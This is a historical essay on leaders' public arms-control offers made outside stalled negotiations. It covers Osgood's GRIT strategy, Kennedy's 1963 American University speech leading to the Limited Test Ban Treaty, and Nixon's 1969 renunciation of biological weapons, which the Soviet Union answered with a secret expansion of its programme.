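# Public arms control offers by national leaders when formal talks are stuck

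## Public offers by leaders and why they are tried

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from surface ships. The withdrawal was neither required by a treaty nor the result of negotiations. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded within seven days with his own list of cuts. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, treat the exchange as the most relevant example of arms reduction by executive decision, which needs no legislative vote.

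Bush's announcement was a public leader offer, meaning a head of state's public announcement of arms limits or terms, made outside the formal talks on the subject. (Soviet general secretaries count, though not all of them held the formal title.) The term partly overlaps with an older one, the unilateral initiative, which is a step of restraint that a state takes without first getting its rival to agree to match it. The overlap is partial because a leader can propose treaty terms in a speech without restraining anything, and a state can restrain itself without a speech. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States withdrew its missiles from Turkey under an unwritten deal, on condition that the Soviet side kept it secret. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) still classes that as a reciprocal unilateral measure. Neither term means unilateral disarmament,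 which is scrapping a whole arsenal regardless of what the other side does. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), Horowitz remarked that people too easily took unilateral initiatives and unilateral disarmament for "blood brothers rather than distant cousins".

Such offers come in four forms:

- An act already ordered. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men in two years, whatever happened in the coming talks on conventional forces.
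- A pledge that holds while others hold to it. In June 1963 President Kennedy stopped American nuclear tests in the atmosphere for as long as the Soviet Union did not test there.
- A conditional offer, meaning a promise of restraint that takes effect, or lasts, only if the rival does something in return. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic arsenals, for a year past its expiry in February 2026 if the United States did likewise, as VietNamNet, in *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, reports.
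- A proposal of terms for a treaty. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed the elimination of all nuclear weapons by the year 2000.

Kennedy's pledge was also technically conditional, since Soviet tests would have ended it. In practice it differed because his restraint began at once, before the Soviets had agreed to anything. A single speech can also contain more than one form of offer, as Kennedy's did when he called for a test ban treaty in the same address.

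The form of an offer determines what the first mover (the state that makes the offer or takes the first step) gives up, and when. A bargaining chip is a weapon or programme that is valuable in talks because a government can give it up in exchange for something. A leader who orders a cut outright gives up the chip before the rival has given anything in return. A bare proposal gives up nothing, so it is safe but easy to dismiss as cheap talk, a statement that an insincere leader could make as easily as a sincere one. The opposite of cheap talk is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take than a state that wants agreement.

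### Why formal talks stall

In *Four Approaches to the Arms Race* (1981), the Federation of American Scientists blamed the poor prospects for negotiated limits on mutual suspicion, the momentum of 35 years of weapons procurement, disillusion with arms control and constant change in weapons technology. A president can do something about some such obstacles but very little about others.

A public offer can sometimes get around a dispute over verification, the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping its word. Verification was the issue on which negotiations for a comprehensive test ban failed during the testing halts of 1958–61, and Bunn and Holloway write that another attempt after the Cuban crisis failed over the same question of on-site inspections. A leader can instead propose a narrower limit that each side can monitor from its own territory, which is part of the appeal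 of a ban on tests in the atmosphere. He can also open his own sites to foreign visitors, which *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) discusses as "demonstrative verification". But a public offer doesn't give him the right to inspect the other country's sites. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the pandemic halted them in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments had to rely largely on their own intelligence. A promise to stay under the treaty's old limits would leave them in the same position.

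Linkage, the tying of one issue to the settlement of another, is easier to overcome with a public offer, at least when the link is weak. At the end of the 1960s, Soviet negotiators wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons alone in 1969, and by March 1971 American officials saw a substantial Soviet shift towards treating the two separately. A public offer is less likely to break a link that the rival values, because a president can drop only his own conditions. In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks with Washington, while the Trump administration insists that any new agreement include China. An offer may even look like an attempt to create a new link. When Gorbachev declared a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 (a halt, usually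 for a fixed time and open to reversal), some American officials suspected that its real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

Domestic institutions can also block an agreement. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a Russian one needs a majority of the Duma, the lower house of parliament. START II, a treaty on deeper strategic cuts, went to the Duma in June 1995 and was still there when Bunn and Holloway wrote in early 1998. Military services and ministries can hold up a concession long before it reaches a vote. A leader's public move is probably most effective against this kind of obstacle. According to Bidgood and Revill, Bush drew up his 1991 measures with virtually no input from the agencies. Gorbachev had by 1985 begun to replace senior foreign policy officials with people closer to his own views. In May 2000 George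 W. Bush, then a candidate, rejected formal negotiations in general as too slow and their results as too expensive to implement. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) published a sceptical reply questioning whether unilateral Russian action would really satisfy Americans when it concerned the weapons that most directly threatened their own territory.

Acting by order is a shortcut, but a later leader can reverse the decision the same way. It also doesn't remove opposition on the other side. Several of Gorbachev's senior advisers strongly opposed responding to Bush with similar steps. However, a public offer can also win support inside the rival country. The Soviet Union had stopped testing anti-satellite weapons and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration instead tested one in 1985. Congress then cut off money for tests against objects in space for a year, on condition that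 the Soviet halt continued.

Offers of restraint are harder to make when the two sides' forces are unequal. *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, in The Straits Times, gives an estimate of roughly 410 Chinese warheads in 2023 against about 3,708 American ones, and a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030. Beijing cites the gap as its reason for staying out of talks. President Trump gave the larger side's view after meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November 2026, when he said it was very hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half." Separate national steps have an advantage over a treaty here, because each state can fit its restraint to its own forces. *تقرير*, in Lebanon24, summarises a proposal of this kind by Senator Edward Markey, under which the United States and Russia would each come down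 to 1,000 weapons and China would only have to refrain from large further increases while they did so. Someone in Washington would still have to defend the larger American cut. President Carter met a small version of this problem when he wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, which the Soviet Union did not have, and asked for Soviet restraint in some other field. The Soviet Union replied that both sides should renounce neutron bombs, which would have required no cuts to its own forces, and the Americans rejected the reply as inadequate.

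Leaders make these offers amid distrust, and each side tends to think less of a proposal because its adversary made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. Two examples came in one week of July 1985, when American officials saw Gorbachev's test moratorium as a "grandstand call" and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed Reagan's invitation to watch a nuclear test in Nevada as a deliberate distraction. A leader can try to overcome this distrust by acting instead of proposing, but even actions may not be enough. Between 1953 and 1961 Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration attributed the cuts to economic need and called them militarily insignificant in a nuclear age. It may have been partly right about the economics, since Bunn and Holloway also think economic factors played a major role. The cuts could have come from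 sincerity or from economic pressure alone, and Khrushchev was boasting about his missiles at the same time.

### Osgood's answer to distrust

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed a strategy he called GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) to deal with this last obstacle. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a Harvard audience that every military move drew a matching move and confirmed each camp's picture of the other. Negotiation in that atmosphere seemed futile to him. But the arms race also showed that the two powers responded to each other very readily, and he saw no reason why they should respond only to threats. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962.

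Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, later set out the method as ten rules. The first mover begins by making clear that its whole policy has changed, because threats and promises issued together destroy each other's credibility. It announces a particular step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond without specifying how. Osgood thought that specifying the response would sound like a demand with a penalty attached, and that nothing softens an opponent more than making a concession voluntarily. The first mover carries out the step on the announced date, as visibly as it can, whether or not the rival has promised anything.

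Other rules protect the first mover. It keeps enough nuclear weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. It varies its steps by subject and region, so that no single part of its defences is weakened too much and the rival does not always feel pressure at the same point. It starts with small steps because, Osgood warned, a large and sudden concession could look like a loss of confidence and tempt the rival to push harder. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be bigger. If not, the first mover keeps taking steps of about the same risk for a considerable time.

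Bush's 1991 offer broke Osgood's rule about starting small, and Gorbachev responded about a week later. But U.S.-Soviet relations were already good by then, and Osgood meant his advice for hostile countries.

The least settled part of the scheme is how long a government should go on alone. The 1962 rules, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), call for persistence even through "events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere". Bidgood noted in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood's later criteria put much more weight on protecting the first mover if the other side defects. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), described the steps as reversible without major harm to a government's security. That is reassuring at home, but it also makes the steps weaker proof of good faith.

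Two objections are more fundamental. Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who pointed out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who was honest about small things will stay honest as the stakes rise and there is more to gain by cheating. Horowitz doubted that mistaken perceptions were the problem. If the Cold War was a clash of national interests, a series of friendly gestures would leave its causes in place. GRIT does seem to address only one of several causes of deadlock. Osgood hoped that reducing suspicion would also reduce resistance to inspection, but he offered no comparable remedy for unequal arsenals.

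Tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), requires less patience than GRIT. The first mover takes one cooperative step, then waits and copies whatever the rival did last. Bunn and Holloway illustrate the difference with warheads on missiles already due for destruction. A government using GRIT removes 50 warheads in view of the other side's satellites, says that it plans to remove more, and invites similar steps. A government using tit-for-tat removes 50, tells the press, asks for nothing, and removes no more until the rival has done something equivalent. They add a bargaining version, conditional reciprocity, in which the government removes 100 warheads if the rival removes 100 or does something equivalent. Horowitz would not have accepted this version as a unilateral initiative, because for him a genuine initiative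 made no demand for a return. Tit-for-tat limits the first mover's exposure to a single step, but if the rival misses that step or takes it for a trick, the exchange never starts.

### Judging the result

A leader's public offer can be judged by whether the rival reciprocated with a matching or comparable step, by treaty or without one, whether the talks progressed, and whether the restraint lasted. A single offer can succeed on one of these tests and fail on another. Khrushchev's troop cuts brought no American reciprocation. But Bunn and Holloway think the wider run of Soviet gestures after Stalin's death reduced American distrust enough to help bring about the Geneva summit and the Austrian State Treaty, both in 1955, so diplomacy did make some progress. The restraint did not last. In 1961, after Khrushchev had pressured West Berlin and Kennedy had called up reserves and asked for more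 money for missiles, Khrushchev publicly abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

The second question is the hardest to answer, because talks progress for many reasons, often after a delay. Bidgood and Revill found that when an initiative did draw a response, the result was often delayed or indirect. For example, the treaty banning biological weapons came nearly two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and there was very little to show for his step in the first six months.

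## Kennedy's 1963 speech and the atmospheric test ban

President Kennedy announced a halt to US atmospheric nuclear tests in a graduation speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Matthew Bunn wrote in a Belfer Center article that Kennedy's halt led directly to the treaty. But Kennedy spoke after almost five years of negotiations among the three governments and months of private letters.

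### The moratorium and the dispute over inspections

Public offers had also helped to start the negotiations. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its nuclear tests on its own. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the political pressure this put on Washington, where the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to go on testing. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried through a last round of tests, and on 31 October their diplomats began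 negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

Underground tests were the difficulty because seismographs could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Eisenhower also liked the idea of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society, and Soviet officials suspected something close to this. The Soviet side at first demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers made matters worse by announcing that many more earthquakes would look like tests than the Geneva experts had assumed. They were wrong because Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody established the error for several years.

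In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed to set the underground problem aside and ban only tests in the atmosphere. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, insisted on a complete ban, but in May he suggested allowing a fixed number of inspections instead of voting on each one. The two sides then argued about the number. Most of the figures below come from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

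| Date | Inspections a year the Americans wanted | Inspections a year the Soviets would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Khrushchev had no comparable method. According to Burr and Montford, he hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and he later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position." If he meant it, a smaller American number would have been of limited help, because even one inspector could have seen what he wanted to hide.

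The negotiators came close to a partial settlement in the spring of 1960. They agreed on a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

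The testing halt lasted until 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed tests under pressure from his military and during a crisis over West Berlin. That autumn, an American official estimated that Soviet preparations had probably begun in the spring, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. On 3 September, Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, appealed to Khrushchev to agree at once to stop atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union exploded another device the next day. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

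After the Cuban missile crisis, in a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev again accepted the principle of on-site inspection and offered two or three inspections a year, along with three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. He thought this matched an American figure, because he understood that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten, that this was already a large reduction, and that he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move.

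Khrushchev had made a real concession in private by persuading his colleagues to accept inspections, but he got nothing in return and looked foolish at home. A Soviet official named Zhukov said that the leadership felt "hoodwinked", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov claimed that Kennedy's science adviser had told him two or three inspections would be enough.

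Kennedy also had little room to compromise. He would consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban, and their testimony against a treaty could have defeated it in the Senate.

### Private contacts in the spring of 1963

Kennedy turned to a private citizen, Norman Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and co-chaired SANE, an American organisation that campaigned against nuclear testing. Cousins had met Khrushchev in December 1962 on behalf of the Pope. Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that Kennedy saw Cousins for 80 minutes on 12 March 1963 and asked him to go back and convince Khrushchev that the United States genuinely wanted a treaty.

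Norman Cousins and Khrushchev met in April at Khrushchev's retreat on the Black Sea. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins recalled that Khrushchev complained at length that the Americans had asked for six inspections as soon as he agreed to three. Cousins eventually packed his briefcase and said he was going home to report failure. Khrushchev told him to sit down and agreed to start again. He accepted that there had been an honest misunderstanding but said the next move was Kennedy's.

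Letters were going to Moscow at the same time. Kennedy's staff handed *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* to the Soviet ambassador on 11 April. In it, Kennedy also called the inspection quarrel an "honest misunderstanding" and offered to send a senior personal representative for an informal talk with as little publicity as possible. Khrushchev accepted on 30 April.

Kennedy and Macmillan sent Khrushchev a joint letter about the test ban, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, dated 15 April 1963. They wrote that the difference between three inspections and seven "should not be impossible to resolve", and described a further impasse over procedure. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would follow easily, while the Western governments would not fix a number until they knew how the inspections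 would work. Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send very senior representatives to Moscow with authority to deal directly with Khrushchev. He agreed to receive them, and the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates the first real headway to that acceptance, which came before Kennedy's speech.

Cousins came home convinced that Kennedy should make his next move in public. On 30 April he proposed a speech that would "create a whole new context for the pursuit of peace". Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, worked partly from a draft by Cousins. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, Kennedy and Sorensen kept the contents from the State Department and the Pentagon until the last moment, in case officials there tried to stop it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was still commenting on the draft by telephone on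 9 June, the day before Kennedy spoke.

### The speech and the pledge

Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union, which was unusual for a president in 1963. He reminded them of what the Soviet people had suffered in the Second World War. He said that the two strongest countries would be the primary targets in a total war. He also said that both were caught in a cycle in which suspicion on one side bred suspicion on the other. He acknowledged the differences between the two systems but argued that each side had a deep interest in halting the arms race.

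He then announced that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, aimed at an early agreement on a comprehensive test ban. To show good faith, he also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He added that a declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty, though he hoped it would help achieve one.

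The pledge did little to limit the American weapons programme in the short run. Neither superpower had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since December 1962, American laboratories had the results of the large 1962 series to analyse, and underground testing could continue. Kennedy also kept the means to break the pledge. Decisions from a test preparations meeting on 18 June, eight days after the speech, still covered overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at Johnston Island, a test base in the Pacific, according to a State Department list of documents.

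A permanent halt to atmospheric testing would have been a more serious sacrifice. When officials discussed renewing the Kennedy-Macmillan appeal in late 1961, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that it would be hard to test underground effectively and quickly enough. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that American superiority depended on an energetic test programme "in all environments". But Kennedy had promised only that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, so a Soviet leader who doubted him could reasonably have concluded that a hostile president would have made the same promise.

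The political backlash came sooner. Senator Barry Goldwater called the decisions a "dreadful mistake", and Representative Craig Hosmer said that going "hat in hand to Moscow" would prove fruitless, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*. But Senator Thomas Dodd welcomed the announcement. He had co-written a Senate resolution against atmospheric tests, so the kind of restraint Kennedy chose already had support in the Senate.

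### From the speech to the treaty

The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the entire speech and let the press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The government censored its press, so this was a deliberate choice. On 20 June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.

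The larger change came on 2 July, when Khrushchev said in a speech in East Berlin that the Soviet Union was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, leaving underground tests aside. He had rejected such a treaty until late that spring, although the United States had proposed versions of it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. He coupled this with a proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

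The Western envoys, Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. He told them he would allow no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations. Harriman saw no use in arguing. He and Hailsham put on record that their governments preferred a complete ban, then said they would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute that had blocked the talks since 1958.

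Khrushchev made other requests, including a freeze on military budgets at 1963 levels. Andrei Gromyko, his foreign minister, pressed hard for the non-aggression pact. But the Soviet side did not make the pact a condition of the treaty, which the negotiators initialled on 25 July. The three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

Kennedy still needed the Senate's consent. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty on conditions that included continued testing and better national means of monitoring, and the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The treaty entered into force on 10 October.

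The treaty has proved far more durable than the moratorium. The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China refused to sign and continued for years. But Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. Kennedy had hoped that a complete ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

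### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw the treaty as one step in a longer exchange of concessions. He called his article "The Kennedy Experiment" because he thought the months after June 1963 were a real-life trial of Osgood's GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood also treats Kennedy's approach as a case of GRIT.

Etzioni's account begins with the speech and the pledge. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a Western-backed plan to send United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for the Hungarian delegation at the UN. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The hotline and the test ban followed. In the autumn the two governments agreed in principle to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and Kennedy approved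 the sale of about $250 million worth of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

Most of these steps required little sacrifice, as Etzioni recognized. He regarded the testing pledge as mainly a psychological gesture. Missiles were already replacing bombers, and the United States had no good way to verify Khrushchev's announcement about bombers. It is also hard to tell which steps were replies to earlier ones, because some may have had other motives. The Soviet Union needed wheat after a bad harvest, and the Cuban crisis had clearly shown the need for a hotline.

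By late autumn the exchange was slowing down, which Etzioni attributed largely to Washington. Officials worried that Western publics had begun to expect too much. Allies objected, West Germany most bitterly, and a presidential election was a year away. Soviet leaders had started to make offers of their own, rather than just taking American concessions and pressing for more, as critics had warned. The administration had to answer these offers or see the good mood fade. If Etzioni is right, the United States, which had moved first, lost interest in the exchange while the Soviet Union was still responding.

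Bunn thinks Etzioni's account is incomplete, because initiatives continued under President Johnson after Kennedy's assassination in November. Bunn's own list of matching steps from the period includes cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in front-line troops in Central Europe.

### What the speech added

Wittner calls the speech "the catalyst" for the treaty. The strongest reason to doubt this is that Khrushchev had already agreed to receive the envoys. The *New York Times* report of 11 June, the day after the speech, described his consent to the talks as the "big new fact". The talks resulted from the private offer made in April.

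Khrushchev's consent to talks did not mean that he would accept a partial ban, however. He changed his mind about that between late spring and 2 July, a period that included both the speech and a worsening quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. On 18 July Harriman reported a theory that Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, by getting as many countries as possible to join something the Chinese would refuse. At about the same time, Khrushchev was receiving a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping, who attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues. The quarrel explains the timing at least as well as the speech does. Khrushchev also had older motives, including fear of a West German bomb and his need to show results for his policy of dealing with the West.

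Khrushchev also withdrew his offer of two or three inspection visits five weeks after the speech. If Kennedy had reduced Soviet distrust much, Khrushchev might have been expected to keep the offer or improve on it. The treaty succeeded because it required less trust than the earlier proposals had.

The speech probably helped in two more modest ways. Khrushchev had told Cousins that the next move was Kennedy's, and the speech was such a move. It also helped Khrushchev answer China and Albania, which accused him of having surrendered to a "paper tiger" over Cuba. He could publish and cite an American president's public statement that the two countries shared an interest in peace, which he could not do with a private letter. He told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He had good reason to be gracious then, since the negotiators had initialled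 the treaty the day before, but the decision to publish the text came weeks earlier.

Kennedy also had to persuade Americans. Cousins recalled that for a long time most of the mail reaching Congress opposed a test ban. The speech opened the public argument for a ban before there was a treaty text to attack. But the campaign that followed and the promises to the Joint Chiefs probably did more to win over senators.

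The pledge is the part of the speech that is hardest to credit for the treaty. It lowered the risk that an American test would wreck the talks, and it gave Khrushchev a little evidence that Kennedy was serious. But in September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan had also proposed that all sides stop atmospheric tests, without inspections, and Khrushchev had gone on testing. The Cuban crisis, the open Soviet break with China and the end of the big American and Soviet test series all came between that appeal and the treaty.

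## Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He asked for nothing in return, and he seems to have given Moscow no private notice. By April 1972 both countries had signed a treaty banning these weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began a large secret expansion of its biological weapons programme.

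### The dispute in Geneva

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let countries keep making them, and the United States had never ratified it. In the late 1960s an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva discussed a broader ban. Britain suggested in July 1968 that biological weapons might be easier to deal with first, and in 1969 it submitted a draft convention on them alone. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon.

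A joint treaty on chemical and biological weapons was awkward for Washington because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Soviet Union denounced their use as "a crime against humanity", according to Bidgood and Revill, and a group of non-aligned countries drafted a UN resolution that interpreted the Geneva Protocol as covering both. A separate treaty on biological weapons would avoid that argument.

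### Why American officials thought they could do without the weapons

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy in April 1969. Public controversy was growing over open-air tests of nerve agent and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition for a comprehensive review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the review in May. Nixon later said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that the government had not carried out such a review in over 15 years.

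The president's science advisers concluded that biological weapons acted slowly, had unpredictable effects and kept poorly in storage. They thought the weapons had little use on the battlefield and limited value for deterrence or retaliation, for which the United States already had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal. The Army had some grounds to disagree, because by its own calculations, trials on land and at sea had shown that a large-scale attack could work. But it had only a limited stock of agents and few means of delivering them, and officers were generally uncomfortable with such weapons. After much disagreement between agencies, the National Security Council met on 18 November and favoured ending the offensive programme.

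Officials also worried that the weapons would spread. The CIA had reported in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire at least some chemical or biological weapons with few obstacles. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that weaker enemies could copy.

Nixon seems to have seen the question as military and political rather than ethical. He was privately dismissive of the later treaty and left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

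### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced all use of biological weapons that kill or incapacitate, even in retaliation. He ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of its stocks of these weapons, and he endorsed the principles of the British draft convention. He said he hoped other nations would follow, but the American decision did not depend on it.

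Nixon conceded much less on chemical weapons. He repeated that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, extended that promise to incapacitating ones, and said he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. He kept the chemical arsenal because officials considered it important for deterrence. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the classified order issued the same day, began by dropping the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare", which had led people to treat the two as one subject.

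The November announcement left the status of toxins unclear. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, but they are not alive and do not spread from person to person, so the Army could class them as chemicals. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, including synthetic ones.

Nixon kept research for defence, such as immunisation and preventing the spread of disease. This exception was reasonable, but it made the renunciation harder for a suspicious outsider to check. Researchers trying to protect people from a germ may have to study how infectious it is and how it behaves in the air, which weapons designers also need to know. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) later described peaceful and military disease research as virtually indistinguishable, and Soviet officials could have made the same complaint about American laboratories.

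### Destruction in public view

The Army began destroying its stocks in 1971 and had largely finished by the end of 1972. American and foreign reporters watched, and the government converted the weapons facilities to other uses. Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could easily follow all this.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials visited former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The conversion had hardly begun, and a reporter covering the visit for *Science* wondered whether the Russians suspected that weapons research was continuing.

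The public disposal was strong evidence that the known stocks were gone, but much weaker evidence that the United States had no programme elsewhere, since touring a disused building could not rule one out.

The renunciation was a stronger signal of good intentions than Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, which he could have reversed in a day. Rebuilding a destroyed arsenal would have taken far longer. But a hostile government that considered its biological weapons nearly useless might have destroyed them too, so the step did not reveal much about American intentions in general.

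### The Soviet change of position and the treaty

In August 1970 American diplomats in Geneva reported signs that the Soviet Union might accept a separate treaty, and in March 1971 the Soviets submitted a draft convention on biological weapons and toxins alone. American and Soviet negotiators then settled most of the text. They presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

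The convention, which entered into force in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. It allows them to hold germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes. It has no verification system, though President Trump proposed in 2025 to create one with the help of AI. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

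According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The verification provisions seem to have dealt mainly with investigating complaints, so removing them may have reduced protection only modestly. Still, neither superpower pressed for a strong treaty. Several historians think both cared more about the nuclear missile talks and hoped an agreement on biological weapons would help those talks progress.

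Nixon's announcement probably helped produce the convention. It put the United States behind the British approach, and it made a separate ban look practical because one of the two largest military powers had already accepted the main obligation. But the Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their position. Their relations with China had worsened into armed border clashes in 1969, and they wanted better relations with Washington. They may also have found the treaty easy to accept because they did not intend to obey it.

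### The programme that continued

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. According to Zilinskas, it decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much more advanced one, using the new techniques of genetic engineering. The main records remain secret, so this account depends largely on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme but had no access to top-level decisions.

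Two men did the most to bring about the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to rescue Soviet biology after Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. He seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for modern biology only if scientists promised weapons. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody at the Central Committee would support an offer of ten drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but the scientists he interviewed largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential person behind the programme.

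The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side. Some officers in his ministry thought that biological weapons were ineffective and that the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. Nixon's advisers had reasoned in much the same way, and Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have encouraged these sceptics. The sceptics lost the argument. In 1971, when Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban, a secret order gave military biotechnology high priority and set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the weapons work.

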